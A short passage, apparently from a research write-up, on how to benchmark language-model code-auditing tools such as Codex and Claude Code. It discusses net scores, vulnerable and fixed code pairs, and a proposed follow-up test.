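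The net score may be more useful, because an auditor has to recognise safeguards in both settings. But the most common mistake in the project study was misjudging whether an operation is dangerous, and pairs rarely test for that because the operation in a pair usually was dangerous before the fix.

A good start would be to run the tools from the project study on pairs taken from the same projects. Seven language-model tools are too few to establish a reliable correlation, but the test could show whether Codex's large advantage over Claude Code also appears on fixed code.
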